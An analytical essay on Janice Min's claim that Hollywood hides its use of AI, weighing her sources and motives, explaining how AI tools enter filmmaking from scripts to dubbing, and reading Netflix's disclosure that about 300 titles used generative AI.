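# Janice Min's claim that Hollywood lies about its use of AI

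## What Janice Min said and how to read it

Janice Min is chief executive of Ankler Media, which publishes The Ankler, a group of subscription newsletters about the film and television business. In February 2026 she told the journalist Peter Kafka that "everyone's lying just a little bit" about artificial intelligence in Hollywood. She meant that studios use AI more than they admit, AI companies misdescribe what their products can do, and writers and other creative people deny using it at all. Fear of AI had helped drive the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023, the industry had kept shrinking since, and studios carrying heavy debt wanted cheaper ways to make things. People who used AI therefore had good reason to keep it to themselves, which makes Min's accusation plausible but also very hard to check.

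### The interview

The conversation came out on 18 February 2026 as an episode of the podcast Channels with Peter Kafka, *Janice Min on Hollywood's Crisis; Reed Duchscher on the Creator Boom* (2026), which Min shared with a talent manager for online stars. Business Insider ran a written version, *A Hollywood insider dishes on Warner Bros., AI, and the state of the industry*. AI was one of several subjects, along with the bidding for Warner Bros. and the end of the streaming boom. Frank Landymore's *Hollywood Is Lying to Everyone About How Much AI They're Using*, on the technology site Futurism, quoted the AI passage at length, and No Film School's *Hollywood's AI Secret Is Out, According to Janice Min* carried most of the same sentences within days.

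Min said studios "are lying about how much they're using it." When Kafka asked whether she meant more or less, she answered, "Using it more." AI companies, she said, "are lying about the capability of their products," and creative people lie "about the fact that they're not using it." She challenged Kafka to find any screenwriter who starts writing without consulting Claude or ChatGPT, the chatbots made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

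She then turned to the Oscars. A year earlier, *The Brutalist* caused a row because its makers had used AI to improve the actors' Hungarian accents. This year, she said, "it is crickets." She said the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, had "a don't ask, don't tell policy", and that she would say "with some certainty" that every best picture nominee had used AI in its production process.

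In the quoted passage, Min gave no example of a studio's false statement, an oversold product or a writer caught lying. She also did not say whether AI companies mislead by overstating or understating, but when an earlier interviewer summarised her view as being that they overstate, she did not object.

### Her access and her interests

Min edited the celebrity magazine Us Weekly, then helped run the group that owned The Hollywood Reporter and Billboard. Mediaite's *Janice Min on The Ankler, Major Upheavals in Hollywood* credits her with reviving the Reporter. The Ankler began in 2017 as the newsletter of Richard Rushfield, a longtime Hollywood journalist. According to Newcomer Pod's *Giving Hollywood the Business* (2021), Min teamed up with him as the venture joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Its readers have included David Zaslav of Warner Bros. Discovery, so her accusation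 is aimed partly at her own readers.

From November 2023, the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, held private meetings about AI with Oscar-winning filmmakers, actors, studio executives and technologists. The Ankler's *First Look* disclosed in August 2026 that Min had attended on condition that what she heard stayed off the record. She may well know of particular cases that she cannot name. This is a reason to take her seriously, but outsiders cannot verify what she heard.

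Min has a commercial interest in the claim. The Rebooting's *Janice Min embraces more with less* reported in 2025 that The Ankler drew 40% of its revenue from subscriptions and 60% from advertising and events. Subscribers pay for an account of Hollywood that studios' press offices won't give them, so The Ankler benefits from the belief that everyone is lying in public. It also sells coverage of AI. In *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?*, Erik Barmack (2026) told readers that he covers Hollywood and AI for paid subscribers. Barmack is a former Netflix executive and runs a production company, according to The Ankler's *Erik Barmack*, so he too has a stake in the business he writes about.

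Advertising gives Min an incentive in the other direction. Studios buy space in trade publications to promote their films to Oscar voters, and Min said in March 2025 that The Ankler was "a beneficiary". When she says that every nominee used AI and studios lie about it, she is talking about her customers. One might expect a publisher in that position to make a sweeping accusation without naming anyone, as she did. But this doesn't show that she softened her claim to protect advertisers, because a journalist bound by off-the-record promises would also leave out names.

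Min's claim is close to earlier reporting in her own newsletter, The Ankler. In the autumn of 2025, Rushfield's *Our Close Encounters of the AI Kind* quoted Barmack on OpenAI's video generator Sora: "Everyone was experimenting, and few in Hollywood were admitting" how dependent they had become. Some of what Min told Kafka a few months later probably came from the newsletter's reporting, so the two accounts should not be counted as independent.

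### What she had said before

Min had been making the point for a year and a half before she made it to Kafka, mostly to Bob Safian, who hosts the business podcast Rapid Response. In July 2024, in Masters of Scale's *What's the next Barbenheimer?*, she told him that a lot of people in Hollywood were using AI "but it's like a shameful secret", and that Disney was using it in special effects without necessarily calling it AI. In Masters of Scale's *What the Oscars tell us about streamers, studios, and Hollywood's future*, recorded after the 2025 ceremony, she called the backlash against *The Brutalist* "ridiculous". In May or June 2025, she said that writers "are using it and won't tell their friends". By early December 2025, in Masters of Scale's *Hollywood's AI rampage*, Safian was already repeating to Min her line about lying, which covered studios, vendors and writers.

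Min's claim grew over those months. In 2024 she spoke of "a lot of people". In December 2025 she guessed that 98% of writers had ChatGPT on their device, and in February 2026 she dared people to find one writer who faces a blank page without a chatbot. Having the app is different from writing with it, since a writer could use it only for something else, such as recipes. Her wording also hardened, from a secret to a lie, and she offered no count or survey in these interviews to account for either change.

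Her use of the word "AI" is looser still. In Masters of Scale's *Hollywood eyes big business at the box office*, the 2025 summer interview, she said of the effects in *Star Wars* and the Marvel films, "call it what you want, but that was AI". The first *Star Wars* came out in 1977, and its effects crew relied heavily on miniatures and optical printing. If those techniques count as AI, almost every effects film ever made used it. Yet in the same answer she complained that "AI" had become a catch word for anything computer-assisted, and in March 2026, in Masters of Scale's *The Oscars 2026 mark a big shift for Hollywood*, she called it a "catchall bogeyman". Between those two interviews she told Kafka that every nominee had used AI, and she did not narrow the term in the words that Landymore and No Film School quoted.

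Her opinion of the products has also changed. In 2024 she told Safian that ordinary listeners would be making a film "as early as next year". By March 2026 she called the new video generators "toys" and described a "novelty curse", in which each one shocks people and then loses its users.

### Two meanings of "AI", four ways of not telling

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or sound from patterns it has learned in training data. Examples include ChatGPT, which can draft a scene, and programs that turn a written description into video. "Machine-learning tool" is a broader term for any software that learns from data, including older tools that clean, track or alter footage without generating whole scenes. A denoiser, for example, learns from many examples what grain and sensor noise look like and removes them from filmed footage.

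Kennedy's group based its first public paper, which The Ankler published in full, on this difference. The group separates AI features embedded in ordinary editing software, generative models that an artist controls step by step, and footage that a machine generates from prompts alone. Its examples of embedded features include noise removal, splitting a recording into separate audio tracks, and rotoscoping, which means cutting a figure out of its background frame by frame. The group wrote that most productions already use such techniques without flagging them as AI. It is arguing for the industry to accept the artist-controlled kind, and it doesn't clearly separate embedded tools from generative ones. It classes wire removal as embedded, though software that erases a stunt wire has to generate a small amount of background that the camera never recorded.

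The other ambiguous word is "lying". A lie is a statement the speaker knows is false and makes to deceive, so someone who denies that AI was used is lying only if they know it was. A studio that never mentions AI is silent, an executive who talks of "innovative tools in the service of storytellers" is vague, and a producer who swears that a film contains no AI, unaware that an effects contractor used some, is honestly mistaken. The last case is plausible because the group's paper describes subcontractors, on the kind of production advertised as made by humans, deciding project by project how to handle new AI features in their standard software.

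Min's own comparisons mostly describe silence. "Don't ask, don't tell" is a rule for people whom nobody has questioned, and in December 2025 she likened AI users to Trump supporters in Los Angeles, who are "not going to say it out loud". Semafor's *Hollywood quietly incorporating AI despite public protest*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation from the summer of 2026, similarly quoted an industry executive as saying that studios "never talk about it in public". TechFeed identifies the executive as a co-founder of ComfyUI, a toolmaker that benefits if people think studios are quietly buying. "Never" is also too strong, since in March 2026 the head of AI at Amazon MGM Studios explained in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) how the company fits AI into its production workflows under human direction.

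So each of Min's sentences has a version that is easy to defend and another that would be news.

| Min's remark | Easy version | Hard version | What the hard version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studios lie about how much AI they use | Studios use machine-learning tools and seldom mention it. Almost certainly true. | Executives knowingly deny or understate their use of generative AI. | A public statement, plus records showing that the speaker knew otherwise at the time |
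| AI companies lie about capability | Companies show their products at their best. True of most sellers. | Companies advertise abilities they know the product lacks. | A specific claim, a test of that version of the product, and evidence of what the company knew |
| Creative people lie about not using AI | Some use chatbots and keep quiet. Very likely true. | Many use generative AI and say that they don't. | An estimate of real use to set beside what people admit |
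| No screenwriter faces a blank page without a chatbot | Many screenwriters have tried one. | All of them write with one. | Nothing could establish it in practice; one exception refutes it |
| Every best picture nominee used AI | Each film went through software with some machine-learning feature. Probable. | Each film's makers used generative AI. | Evidence for ten films, one at a time; one exception refutes it |

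Unlike the rest, the remark about nominees is a claim about use, and it could be entirely true even if nobody lied. The charge against AI companies depends on what they knew and hardly at all on what "AI" means, since the companies choose that label themselves. The charge against studios depends on the meanings of both "lying" and "AI", and a listener who takes both words in their strong senses will hear a far more serious accusation than Min can support.

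### How the press took it

Two of the outlets that picked up the interview were inclined to believe her. No Film School answered the dare about screenwriters with "That might be true" and moved on to whether audiences would mind. PetaPixel's *What Hollywood is Hiding Heading into the Oscars* says it is "hard to disagree" with her about the studios. It argues that AI video has become almost impossible to spot, and that after *The Brutalist* a nominee would be mad to admit using AI. Both points may be right, and they explain why evidence would be scarce if Min were correct. But they are not evidence that she is, because a film made without AI would look the same and its campaign would be just as quiet. The article also compares the nominees with the finalists in the 1988 Olympic 100 metres, most of whom were at some point implicated in doping violations. But the case against the winner, Ben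 Johnson, began with a failed drug test, and the article concedes that film has no equivalent test.

Landymore was more doubtful, for three reasons. One was that Min's story resembles the one AI boosters tell, in which "Hollywood is cooked" and the proof is a viral clip. An example is the fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, which he says was a digital reskin of two real people filmed against a green screen. This is a fair warning about clips, but it mostly doesn't apply to Min, because she said two things a booster would not. She accused both AI companies and studios of lying, and three weeks later she told Safian that Silicon Valley firms "basically want to eliminate humans".

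Landymore also found it hard to believe that most screenwriters use chatbots when artists are so hostile to AI. The objection works against the dare taken literally, since some screenwriter is surely working without a chatbot. It is weak as an argument about most writers, because artists would also be hostile in public if using AI were common and shameful. But this reasoning creates a problem for Min too, because if a writer's denial counts as one more lie, no writer can be believed when they say no. Safian asked Min in December whether she ran anything through an AI to keep up with new films and shows. She said no, and there is no particular reason to doubt her. Screenwriters who say no should get the same benefit of the doubt until somebody has figures that contradict them.

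His best objection is that "AI" can cover powerful algorithms that film crews were using long before ChatGPT. Min's remark about *Star Wars* supports this better than anything in his own article. The objection doesn't weaken the charge against screenwriters, since Claude and ChatGPT are generative AI by any definition. It seriously weakens the claim about the nominees, and somewhat weakens the charge against studios, because a production can use AI in her sense without doing anything that an audience, or an actor worried about being replaced, would object to. To judge those two claims, one has to know which tool a crew used and on what part of the film.

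## How AI tools are used to make a film

A feature film passes through dozens of programs, and often several companies, before release. AI can be used at almost every step, from a chatbot suggesting a title that nobody uses to a model generating the face in a close-up. Some of these uses leave no record, which limits what even an honest producer can say about how AI was used in a finished film.

### Writing and planning

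AI first comes in when someone pastes script pages, an outline or a question into a chatbot. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) explains that such a model starts with the prompt as context and adds each new word to that context before producing the next. The chatbot may produce notes on a weak second act, alternative endings or a draft of the pitch document that a writer takes to a studio. The user could be the writer, a producer or an assistant, and the best record is the chat history in that person's account. If a writer reads the notes and then rewrites the scene alone, the screenplay won't show whether the notes came from a chatbot or a friend.

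Once the script is ready, the production office breaks it down into locations, props, cast and shooting days. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, write that AI-assisted platforms now do this, as well as scheduling and budget modelling, for most studio features. They give no count, so "most" is their impression. The platforms turn the screenplay into lists and timetables, which production staff then correct. None of this is visible in the finished film, and few people outside the production office would object to it.

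### Previsualisation

Before filming, directors plan shots with storyboards and previsualisation (rough images or video of the scenes). An artist gives an image or video model a written description or a sketch, and the model produces pictures within minutes. *Map2Video* (2025) surveyed 34 filmmakers about generative video tools, and many reported using Midjourney and Runway for this work. Many also made films with AI from start to finish, so the survey is better evidence of how filmmakers use the tools than of how many use them. According to Hannan's *AI & the Film Industry* (2026), Martin Scorsese has backed an image-generation start-up that he used for storyboards.

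Camera placement is hard to specify in words, so in the tool that *PrevizWhiz* (2026) describes, the filmmaker first builds a rough 3D scene to guide the model as it generates the video.

These pictures can shape the film without appearing in it. *The limits of disruption*, a 2026 study by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, draws on interviews with twelve effects artists with Hollywood credits. One of them, a studio owner, described using AI-generated work to win a client's first approval, after which artists "had to rebuild everything properly" in conventional software. On a job like that, the image generator influences the design, but none of its output appears in the film. The filmmakers could therefore say there is no AI in the film, but they should still answer yes if asked whether AI was part of the production process.

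### How video generation works

A video generator learns from a very large collection of clips. In the common design, which *NEWTON* (2026) sets out, one network compresses each clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, z. The training program then mixes that grid with random noise, ε, in varying proportions:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + tz

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clip. A second network receives the mixture and a description of the clip, and learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the clip, z − ε. To make a new video, the operator supplies a prompt and often a still image. The program starts from fresh noise, follows the network's estimates step by step to t = 1, and expands the result into frames. The same prompt with different noise gives a different video.

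A text prompt leaves out most of a scene's physics. "A cup falls off a table" fits many speeds, spins and landings, and the model has to fill in one of them. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six current video generators on 600 prompts each and measured the ten-second clips, largely with software that tracks objects' size, position and motion. When working from text, the best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 92 out of 100 for following the prompt and 30 for mechanics and conservation laws. No other model scored above 26 on mechanics. The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the clips were physically correct, but the gap between the two scores is large enough to be credible.

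One possible reason, according to *S2PD* (2026), is that many generators remove noise from the whole clip at once. Early on, while the picture is still vague, different regions may settle on events that are each plausible but can't happen together. The problem gets worse in longer clips. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls coherence across long sequences the most significant remaining limitation.

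As of April 2026, most video models produced standard 8-bit pictures, according to *HDR Video Generation via Latent Alignment with Logarithmic Encoding* (2026). Phone viewers don't notice this limit, but it causes difficulty in cinema. Eight bits allow 256 levels of brightness in each colour channel, too few for a colourist who needs to brighten a dark shot to match the shots around it. The paper presents a way to convert such footage to a wider brightness range, so the problem may not last.

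Filmmakers work around the failures mainly by trying again. Kévin Mendiboure's short film *Catacombs* took 3,229 generations and 242 hours (Dean, 2026, *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*), an average of one generation every four and a half minutes.

### Effects shots and generated backgrounds

A shot is a continuous run of footage between two cuts, and an effects shot is one that artists change or build on a computer. Studios hire outside companies, called vendors, for most of this work. Much of it is tedious, and machine learning has been adopted most readily for the tedious tasks. On *Dune: Part Two*, the Fremen's eyes had to be turned blue in about a thousand shots. Follows (2026), in *To what extent is AI being used in movies and TV today?*, describes how the crew trained CopyCat, a small neural network inside the compositing program Nuke, on a few finished frames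 and used it to colour the rest. Foundry, which sells both products, reported that 40% of the shots needed no manual correction, which left artists around 600 to fix.

In rotoscoping, software draws a moving outline around a figure in the footage, and an artist corrects it. One senior artist told Narayan and colleagues that AI gets "about 75 percent of the way there". Two junior artists in the same study had heard that the job was disappearing but were still doing it by hand all day. The outline remains in the vendor's working files, but a viewer can't tell from the finished shot whether a person or software drew it.

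Some productions use generative AI to create the backgrounds seen on screen. *This Is What Hollywood's AI Future Will Look Like* (Strange, 2026) reports that the Singapore series *Crooks* filmed real actors on mostly empty sets and filled in the surroundings with generative AI. Other crews show a generated landscape on a wall of screens behind the actors, so the camera records both together. The evidence of AI use is then in the files the crew loaded onto the wall, because the footage itself came from an ordinary camera.

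Skilled crews guide and revise what AI tools produce rather than accept the result of a single prompt. In *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX*, Hogg (2026) quotes Kevin Baillie of Eyeline, a Netflix-owned effects company, on the collapsing apartment building in the Argentine series *The Eternaut*. Artists began with a low-resolution model of the building and its city block. They used several image models to restyle an image of it, then used a video model to add movement, and repeated the process many times.

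Baillie also said that his team spends more time "fighting the tools" to get specific results. Artists normally build an effects shot in layers, so that they can darken the sky without changing the street, but a generated picture is a single layer. One of Narayan and colleagues' interviewees explained that if the middle distance is wrong, the artist has to regenerate everything "and hope it behaves". The artists also complained that characters' appearance drifts and that lighting doesn't match between shots. Some of these complaints will soon be out of date, and *Crooks* suggests that a production can work within the limits if it plans for them from the start. Still, the limits explain why a vendor might use a generator for a distant skyline long before using one for a hero's spaceship.

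Crowd scenes also suit AI, which can turn footage of a few extras into a full stadium, because viewers rarely look closely at people in the back rows. Cinesite's research unit has used AI to replicate crowds, but its generative AI lead told Hogg that the unit did not use its technologies directly on productions. Effects crews have filled stadiums with digital extras for decades, so a fake crowd was not necessarily made with AI.

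### Face replacement and de-ageing

Face replacement puts one person's face onto another person's performance, keeping the pose, expression and lighting of the original shot. De-ageing is a form of face replacement in which the new face is a younger version of the actor's own. The artist needs the filmed shot, a mask marking the face to be replaced, and pictures of the new face.

Older face-swapping programs change each frame separately, which gives a good likeness but makes the face flicker because the program ignores the previous frame. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer approach built on a video generator. The artist picks a few keyframes, replaces the face in them with an ordinary image tool and retouches them if necessary. The model uses the edited keyframes and the original footage to generate the frames in between. It works in chunks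 of 81 frames, about three and a half seconds of film, and starts each chunk from the last frame of the previous one so that the joins don't show. The artist edits roughly two frames per chunk instead of the 81 that a frame-by-frame method would need, a fortyfold reduction in manual work by the paper's estimate.

Tests of the face-swapping method used 400 pairings of film-like clips and target faces, with long takes, heavy make-up and objects passing in front of the actor. Its swapped faces moved more naturally than those made by Inswapper, a widely used frame-by-frame program, but Inswapper produced the closer likeness. When the actor and the target looked very different, both programs lost much of the resemblance. *VFace* (2026) lists flicker, drifting identity and inconsistent expressions as unsolved problems in video. Side views and hands across the face remain difficult, and the published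 model works at a resolution well below what a cinema close-up needs. Studios with large budgets make up for these limits with skilled retouching.

Professional crews use AI tools. According to Follows, Rising Sun Pictures blended Anya Taylor-Joy's face with a younger performer's in about 150 shots of *Furiosa*. On *Here*, the company Metaphysic ran a neural network that made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look younger while the cameras rolled, although the live version was not necessarily the one shown in cinemas.

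People apply the label "AI de-ageing" too freely. Narayan and colleagues list *The Irishman* among films that used AI-driven techniques. Follows, who looked at how crews made particular films, says its de-ageing relied on a special camera rig and extensive conventional computer graphics, and that any machine learning on films of that kind served more as a reference aid. His account is more specific and probably more reliable. Since scholars disagree about such a famous example, viewers are unlikely to be able to tell the two methods apart.

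Producers are in a better position because somebody has to collect old footage of the actor, negotiate permission and pay a specialist, and each step creates paperwork.

### Voices, sound and dubbing

Voice conversion takes a recording of one speaker and produces the same words in a target speaker's voice. An encoder reduces the recording to something close to a phonetic transcript, and a decoder generates new speech from that transcript and a numerical description of the target's voice. A sound editor or specialist company runs the system, sometimes with a second performance as raw material. On *The Brutalist*, for example, the film's Hungarian-speaking editor supplied his own pronunciation to the model.

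Separating who is speaking from what they are saying is hard because pitch and timing carry both, King explains, so a system that removes the first speaker's identity may also remove some of the acting. A common shortcut copies the length of each sound and shifts the pitch into the target speaker's range. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists flattened intonation among the weaknesses of one major family of converters. *ProsoCodec* (2026) reports a method that preserves intonation better than earlier ones. Encoder errors can still blur or change a word, and some pairs of voices convert worse than others. King adds that most published research does not address what should happen when the two speakers have different accents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the tool to fix an accent.

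Converted speech can retain traces of the original speaker. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) tries to use these traces to recover the original speaker. An outsider with only the finished film would struggle to do this, because music and effects cover the dialogue. According to King, general detectors can also miss speech from a new kind of generator, and all of them flag some genuine speech as fake. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine lines would produce about 15 false alarms in a film with 1,500 such lines.

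Dialogue cleanup uses a neural network to estimate which parts of a noisy recording are speech, then produces a cleaner track for the sound editor to adjust. The editor's project file may keep the settings, but a listener hears only clear speech. Picture stabilisation estimates how the camera shook and shifts the frames to cancel the movement, which doesn't require machine learning. PYMNTS's *AI: The Best Supporting Actor You'll Never See*, which retells Barmack's reporting for The Ankler, puts dialogue cleanup and stabilisation among the least controversial uses of AI.

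Dubbing may start only when the film is nearly finished, around the final mix, where engineers balance dialogue, music and effects. A translator or a translation program prepares new dialogue, and an actor or a synthetic voice speaks it. Software such as Flawless AI, which *CinemaWorld* (2026) mentions, then reshapes the original actor's lips to fit. Binns and Thomas call AI-assisted dubbing and subtitling standard, and arguably the most widespread use of AI in film. A distributor may order this work country by country, after the director has moved on. The same technique can also change an actor's English dialogue in the original version. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes Netflix's warning to be cautious about such changes.

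### Which uses generate, and which ones show

It is more useful to sort these uses by whether the tool generates new material or alters a recording, and by whether anyone could detect it afterwards, than to group them all as "AI". Detectability has to be judged separately for viewers and producers.

| Use | Generates or alters? | Could a viewer detect it? | Could a producer detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
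| Chatbot notes and outlines | Generates text, which may not survive | No | Only from the writer or the chat history |
| Previsualisation | Generates images that stay out of the film | No | Usually, from the planning files |
| Rotoscoping, dialogue cleanup, stabilisation | Alters | Hardly ever | Only by asking which software settings each artist used |
| Face replacement and de-ageing | Alters a performance by generating a face | Sometimes, but not which method | Yes, because it needs the actor's permission and old footage |
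| Generated backgrounds and crowds | Generates | Sometimes, if the physics or continuity fails | Only if the vendor reports it or hands over working files |
| Voice conversion | Alters a performance by generating speech | Rarely | Usually, because somebody supplies the voices |
| Dubbing with lip alignment | Generates speech, alters lips | The dub yes, the tool rarely | Yes, if the producer ordered the dub |

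Replacing a face or converting a voice both alters recorded material and generates new material. The performance comes from a recording, but a model produces every pixel of the new face and all of the converted speech. Hannan proposes an official rating for films, with a lower tier for AI that automates repetitive tasks and a higher one for AI that generates entire images or sequences. This system would easily separate cleanup from *Crooks*, but it would need a further rule for films in which AI generates only the lead actor's face.

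Whether people notice a use of AI is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Replacing an actor's face can profoundly change a performance, and a producer will almost certainly know about it. An AI-generated rooftop behind a car chase matters much less, and everyone might miss it.

### One film, six vendors, three labels

Suppose a producer divides a film's 1,500 effects shots among six vendors. Each vendor works on its own shots and sends back finished frames. Everything in this table is invented.

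| Vendor | Effects shots | AI use | What the vendor told the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | Noise removal with a learned tool in all 500 | "Standard rendering" |
| B | 350 | Automatic rotoscoping in 300 | "Compositing" |
| C | 250 | De-ageing of the lead actor in 40 | Full details, with the actor's consent |
| D | 200 | Distant skylines from an image generator in 12 | "Digital matte paintings", meaning painted backgrounds |
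| E | 150 | Stunt wires erased and the gaps filled by a learned tool in 90 | "Cleanup" |
| F | 50 | None | "No AI" |

A publicist could call this film "AI-free" by counting only shots that a model generated entirely from a prompt, since the film has none. This definition is narrow but plausible. Hannan recounts that an early reviewer suspected AI in the comedy *Stop! That! Train!* and pointed to an effects credit for a company named Acme AI. The director answered that the film had "ZERO shots conceived by AI", which can be true of a film made with many machine-learning tools.

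If "AI-assisted" means that artists used any machine-learning tool, the label fits 942 of the 1,500 shots, or 63%. Noise removal and rotoscoping, which hardly anyone would call creative work, account for 800 of those 942.

A third definition depends on whether the finished frames contain anything from a generative model. Netflix's guidance describes generative tools as ones that let users "rapidly generate new and creatively unique media". The 12 skylines qualify, so the film was "made with generative AI", though they account for fewer than one in a hundred of its effects shots. The 40 de-aged shots are arguable, because Binns and Thomas treat deepfake and neural rendering technology as distinct from generative AI, but Luo and colleagues' face replacement runs on a video generator. Including those shots raises the total for the same film from 12 to 52, and including the 90 shots in which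 software created the background behind a wire raises it to 142.

Suppose the producer tells a reporter that the film contains no generative AI. She knows about the de-ageing but regards it as an alteration of the actor's own performance. She doesn't know that a freelance artist, working for Vendor D on a tight deadline, used generative AI to make the skylines. D's supervisor saw only good-looking backgrounds and signed a form saying that the company had used no generative tools. The producer received flat, finished frames and couldn't have told from them how the skylines were made. She believes her statement, although it is false under the third definition.

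Companies' rules on AI vary, though large vendors often have strict ones. People interviewed by Narayan and colleagues described keeping clients' material out of public AI models, and an artist who breaks such a rule risks losing work. In a survey of 3D artists reported by Creative Bloq, 46% of companies had no restrictions on AI and 9% banned it, while 18% of respondents had used AI generators for final assets. The respondents included amateurs, so the 18% figure is not an estimate for Hollywood. Artists also get AI tools in software they already own. A contributor to VFX Voice noted that Nuke has "a few ML nodes", meaning built-in machine-learning functions, and expected more. Even a client that demands disclosure relies on each company to comply, as the copyright lawyer Mark Lezama said of Netflix's rules in comments published by his firm, Knobbe Martens.

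Ignorance is therefore a believable excuse for the skylines but a weak one for the de-aged face. The producer also couldn't claim ignorance if D's supervisor had emailed her about the image generator before she spoke to the reporter. If she had told all six vendors that she would rather not hear about their software, she could still truthfully say she didn't know, but she would have deliberately avoided finding out.

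## What studios disclose and what they leave out

Reporters had found people hiding their use of AI before Min accused the studios of lying about it. In 2025 Lila Shapiro reported in Vulture, New York magazine's entertainment site, that workers were passing AI output through human artists to obscure its origin. When an artist redraws a generated picture, the new file looks like a person's work to anyone who inspects it later. Redrawing alone is weak evidence of concealment, because effects artists also rebuild AI images that aren't good enough for the screen. Shapiro's account is stronger evidence because she reported that these workers intended to hide the use of AI.

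Vulture's reporting is still weak evidence about studio executives. The deceived party could be a supervisor, a client or the studio, and an executive who sees only the redrawn picture may honestly believe that a person designed it. But Vulture is independent of Min's newsletter, and its reporting supports her view that people in Hollywood use AI more than they admit. Netflix provides the most useful figure for judging how much more.

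### Netflix's 300 titles

On 16 July 2026, five months after Min's interview, Netflix told investors in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that in 2026 "GenAI workflows have been used in roughly 300 of our titles". The company said the uses ranged from early concepts to delivery, with "the largest concentration of work in post-production", and that use was growing quickly.

*Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) called that number a significant jump from the handful of examples Netflix had discussed before. One was *The Eternaut*. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, had said in 2025 that its crew finished an AI-assisted sequence ten times faster than they could have with conventional methods. Anyone who judged Netflix by those few examples would have badly underestimated how much AI its productions used, which supports the milder version of Min's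 charge. But Netflix volunteered the number, and a company determined to hide its use of AI would be unlikely to do that.

Netflix named three of the 300: the Indian drama *Glory*, the Brazilian series *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*. Their crews used generative tools for larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots, which show where a scene takes place. Such shots rarely depend on an actor's face, so actors have less reason to object to them than to a synthetic performance.

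The same letter lists more than a dozen recent successes with their viewing figures, including *Apex*, an action film starring Charlize Theron. None of the three AI examples is on that list, and Netflix did not say whether any of the hits had used generative AI. Netflix may have chosen the three because they had the most impressive AI sequences, or because it wanted credit from investors without a row over a film star.

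Netflix published no full list and did not say how much AI use it takes for a title to count. Since the uses start at the concept stage, a drama whose designer generated one picture of a possible set might count the same as a documentary with many minutes of AI footage. The phrase about post-production describes where the work was concentrated, not how many titles had any. Several news reports changed "the largest concentration" to "most" of the work, but if crews used AI at five stages, post-production could have the largest share with only 30%.

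Effort alone does not explain the missing list. On the day of the letter, Netflix also released *What We Watched*, its report of viewing hours for each title, so it is used to publishing data at that level. Viewing hours are easier to collect because Netflix's own systems record them, while information about AI has to come from productions and their vendors, who may not know or may not report it. Still, it is hard to arrive at "roughly 300" without an internal list, even an incomplete one.

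The count could therefore be too low if vendors used AI without reporting it, or it could exaggerate AI's contribution to the work on screen if "workflow" was defined too broadly.

Netflix attributes the use of AI to its "creative partners", the filmmakers and companies that make its programmes. Ritwik Kumar, its vice-president of AI strategy, says in *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming* (Lazzaro, 2026) that the company doesn't require producers to use AI or any particular tool. It does go out of its way to offer AI, and when other companies' tools fall short, Kumar's teams help filmmakers build their own. A producer hoping for another commission might feel some pressure to accept, but there is no evidence here that Netflix punishes those who decline.

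### Had all 300 been released?

Press accounts differ on whether subscribers could already watch all of these titles. IBC, a trade publication for broadcasters, wrote of nearly 300 titles "on its platform", and Lazzaro used similar words. *300 Netflix Movies, Series Used Generative AI In 2026* (Ghosh, 2026) described *Glory* as "upcoming" two days after the letter, although IBC counted it among Netflix's "recent titles". In October, The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* reported that about 300 productions had reached viewers over "the past few years".

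Netflix told shareholders when productions used the tools but gave no release dates, so its figure of 300 is best read as the number of titles on which somebody used generative AI between January and mid-July 2026. A series in post-production in June could count even if it came out in November, and a film released in January might not count if its crew had finished the AI work in 2025. All 300 might have been released by mid-July, but the letter gives no reason to think so.

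The A.V. Club's version implies a much lower rate. Spread evenly over three years, 300 titles would be 100 a year, whereas 300 in six and a half months is a rate of about 550 a year. The letter is the better source because it contains Netflix's own wording and false statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. The A.V. Club was retelling The Hollywood Reporter's account of remarks at a Busan film festival panel by Sung Q Lee, who oversees Netflix productions in the Asia-Pacific region.

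Lee was probably repeating the July figure when he said "about 300," so his number isn't evidence that the use of AI stopped growing over the summer. He also didn't list the titles.

### A share of what?

Netflix did not provide a total number of titles to compare with the 300 that used generative AI. The share that used it is 300 / N, where N is the number of titles in the comparison, so the result depends heavily on the choice of N. The totals in this table are invented.

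| The 300 as a share of | Invented total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix's own titles in production between January and mid-July 2026 | 600 | 50% |
| Netflix's own titles released over the past three years | 2,000 | 15% |
| Everything on the service, including old films licensed from other studios | 6,000 | 5% |

The first comparison is the fairest because only titles in production during those months could have used AI then. The last is misleading because it includes films finished decades before image generators existed. A critic could cite the 50% to alarm people, or a publicist the 5% to calm them, without misquoting Netflix.

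A stricter definition of AI use would change the share again. If 100 of the 300 titles used AI only to make planning images that never reached the screen, only the other 200 would count, and the share of the 600 titles in production would fall from half to a third. Netflix could answer both questions by publishing how many titles it had in production and how many contain generated material in the finished version.

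### Half the cost

Sarandos made the most widely repeated claim about savings on that day's earnings call with analysts; it isn't in the letter. He said *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", and IBC quotes him as saying that those minutes "were produced twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options".

*Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the series has five episodes. If each ran for an hour, the 17 minutes of AI footage would make up about 6% of the series. "AI-enhanced" could describe a filmed re-enactment with extra soldiers added, or a battle that a model generated almost entirely. In the remarks that IBC and Gerut quote, Sarandos gave no budget and did not say which older method he meant.

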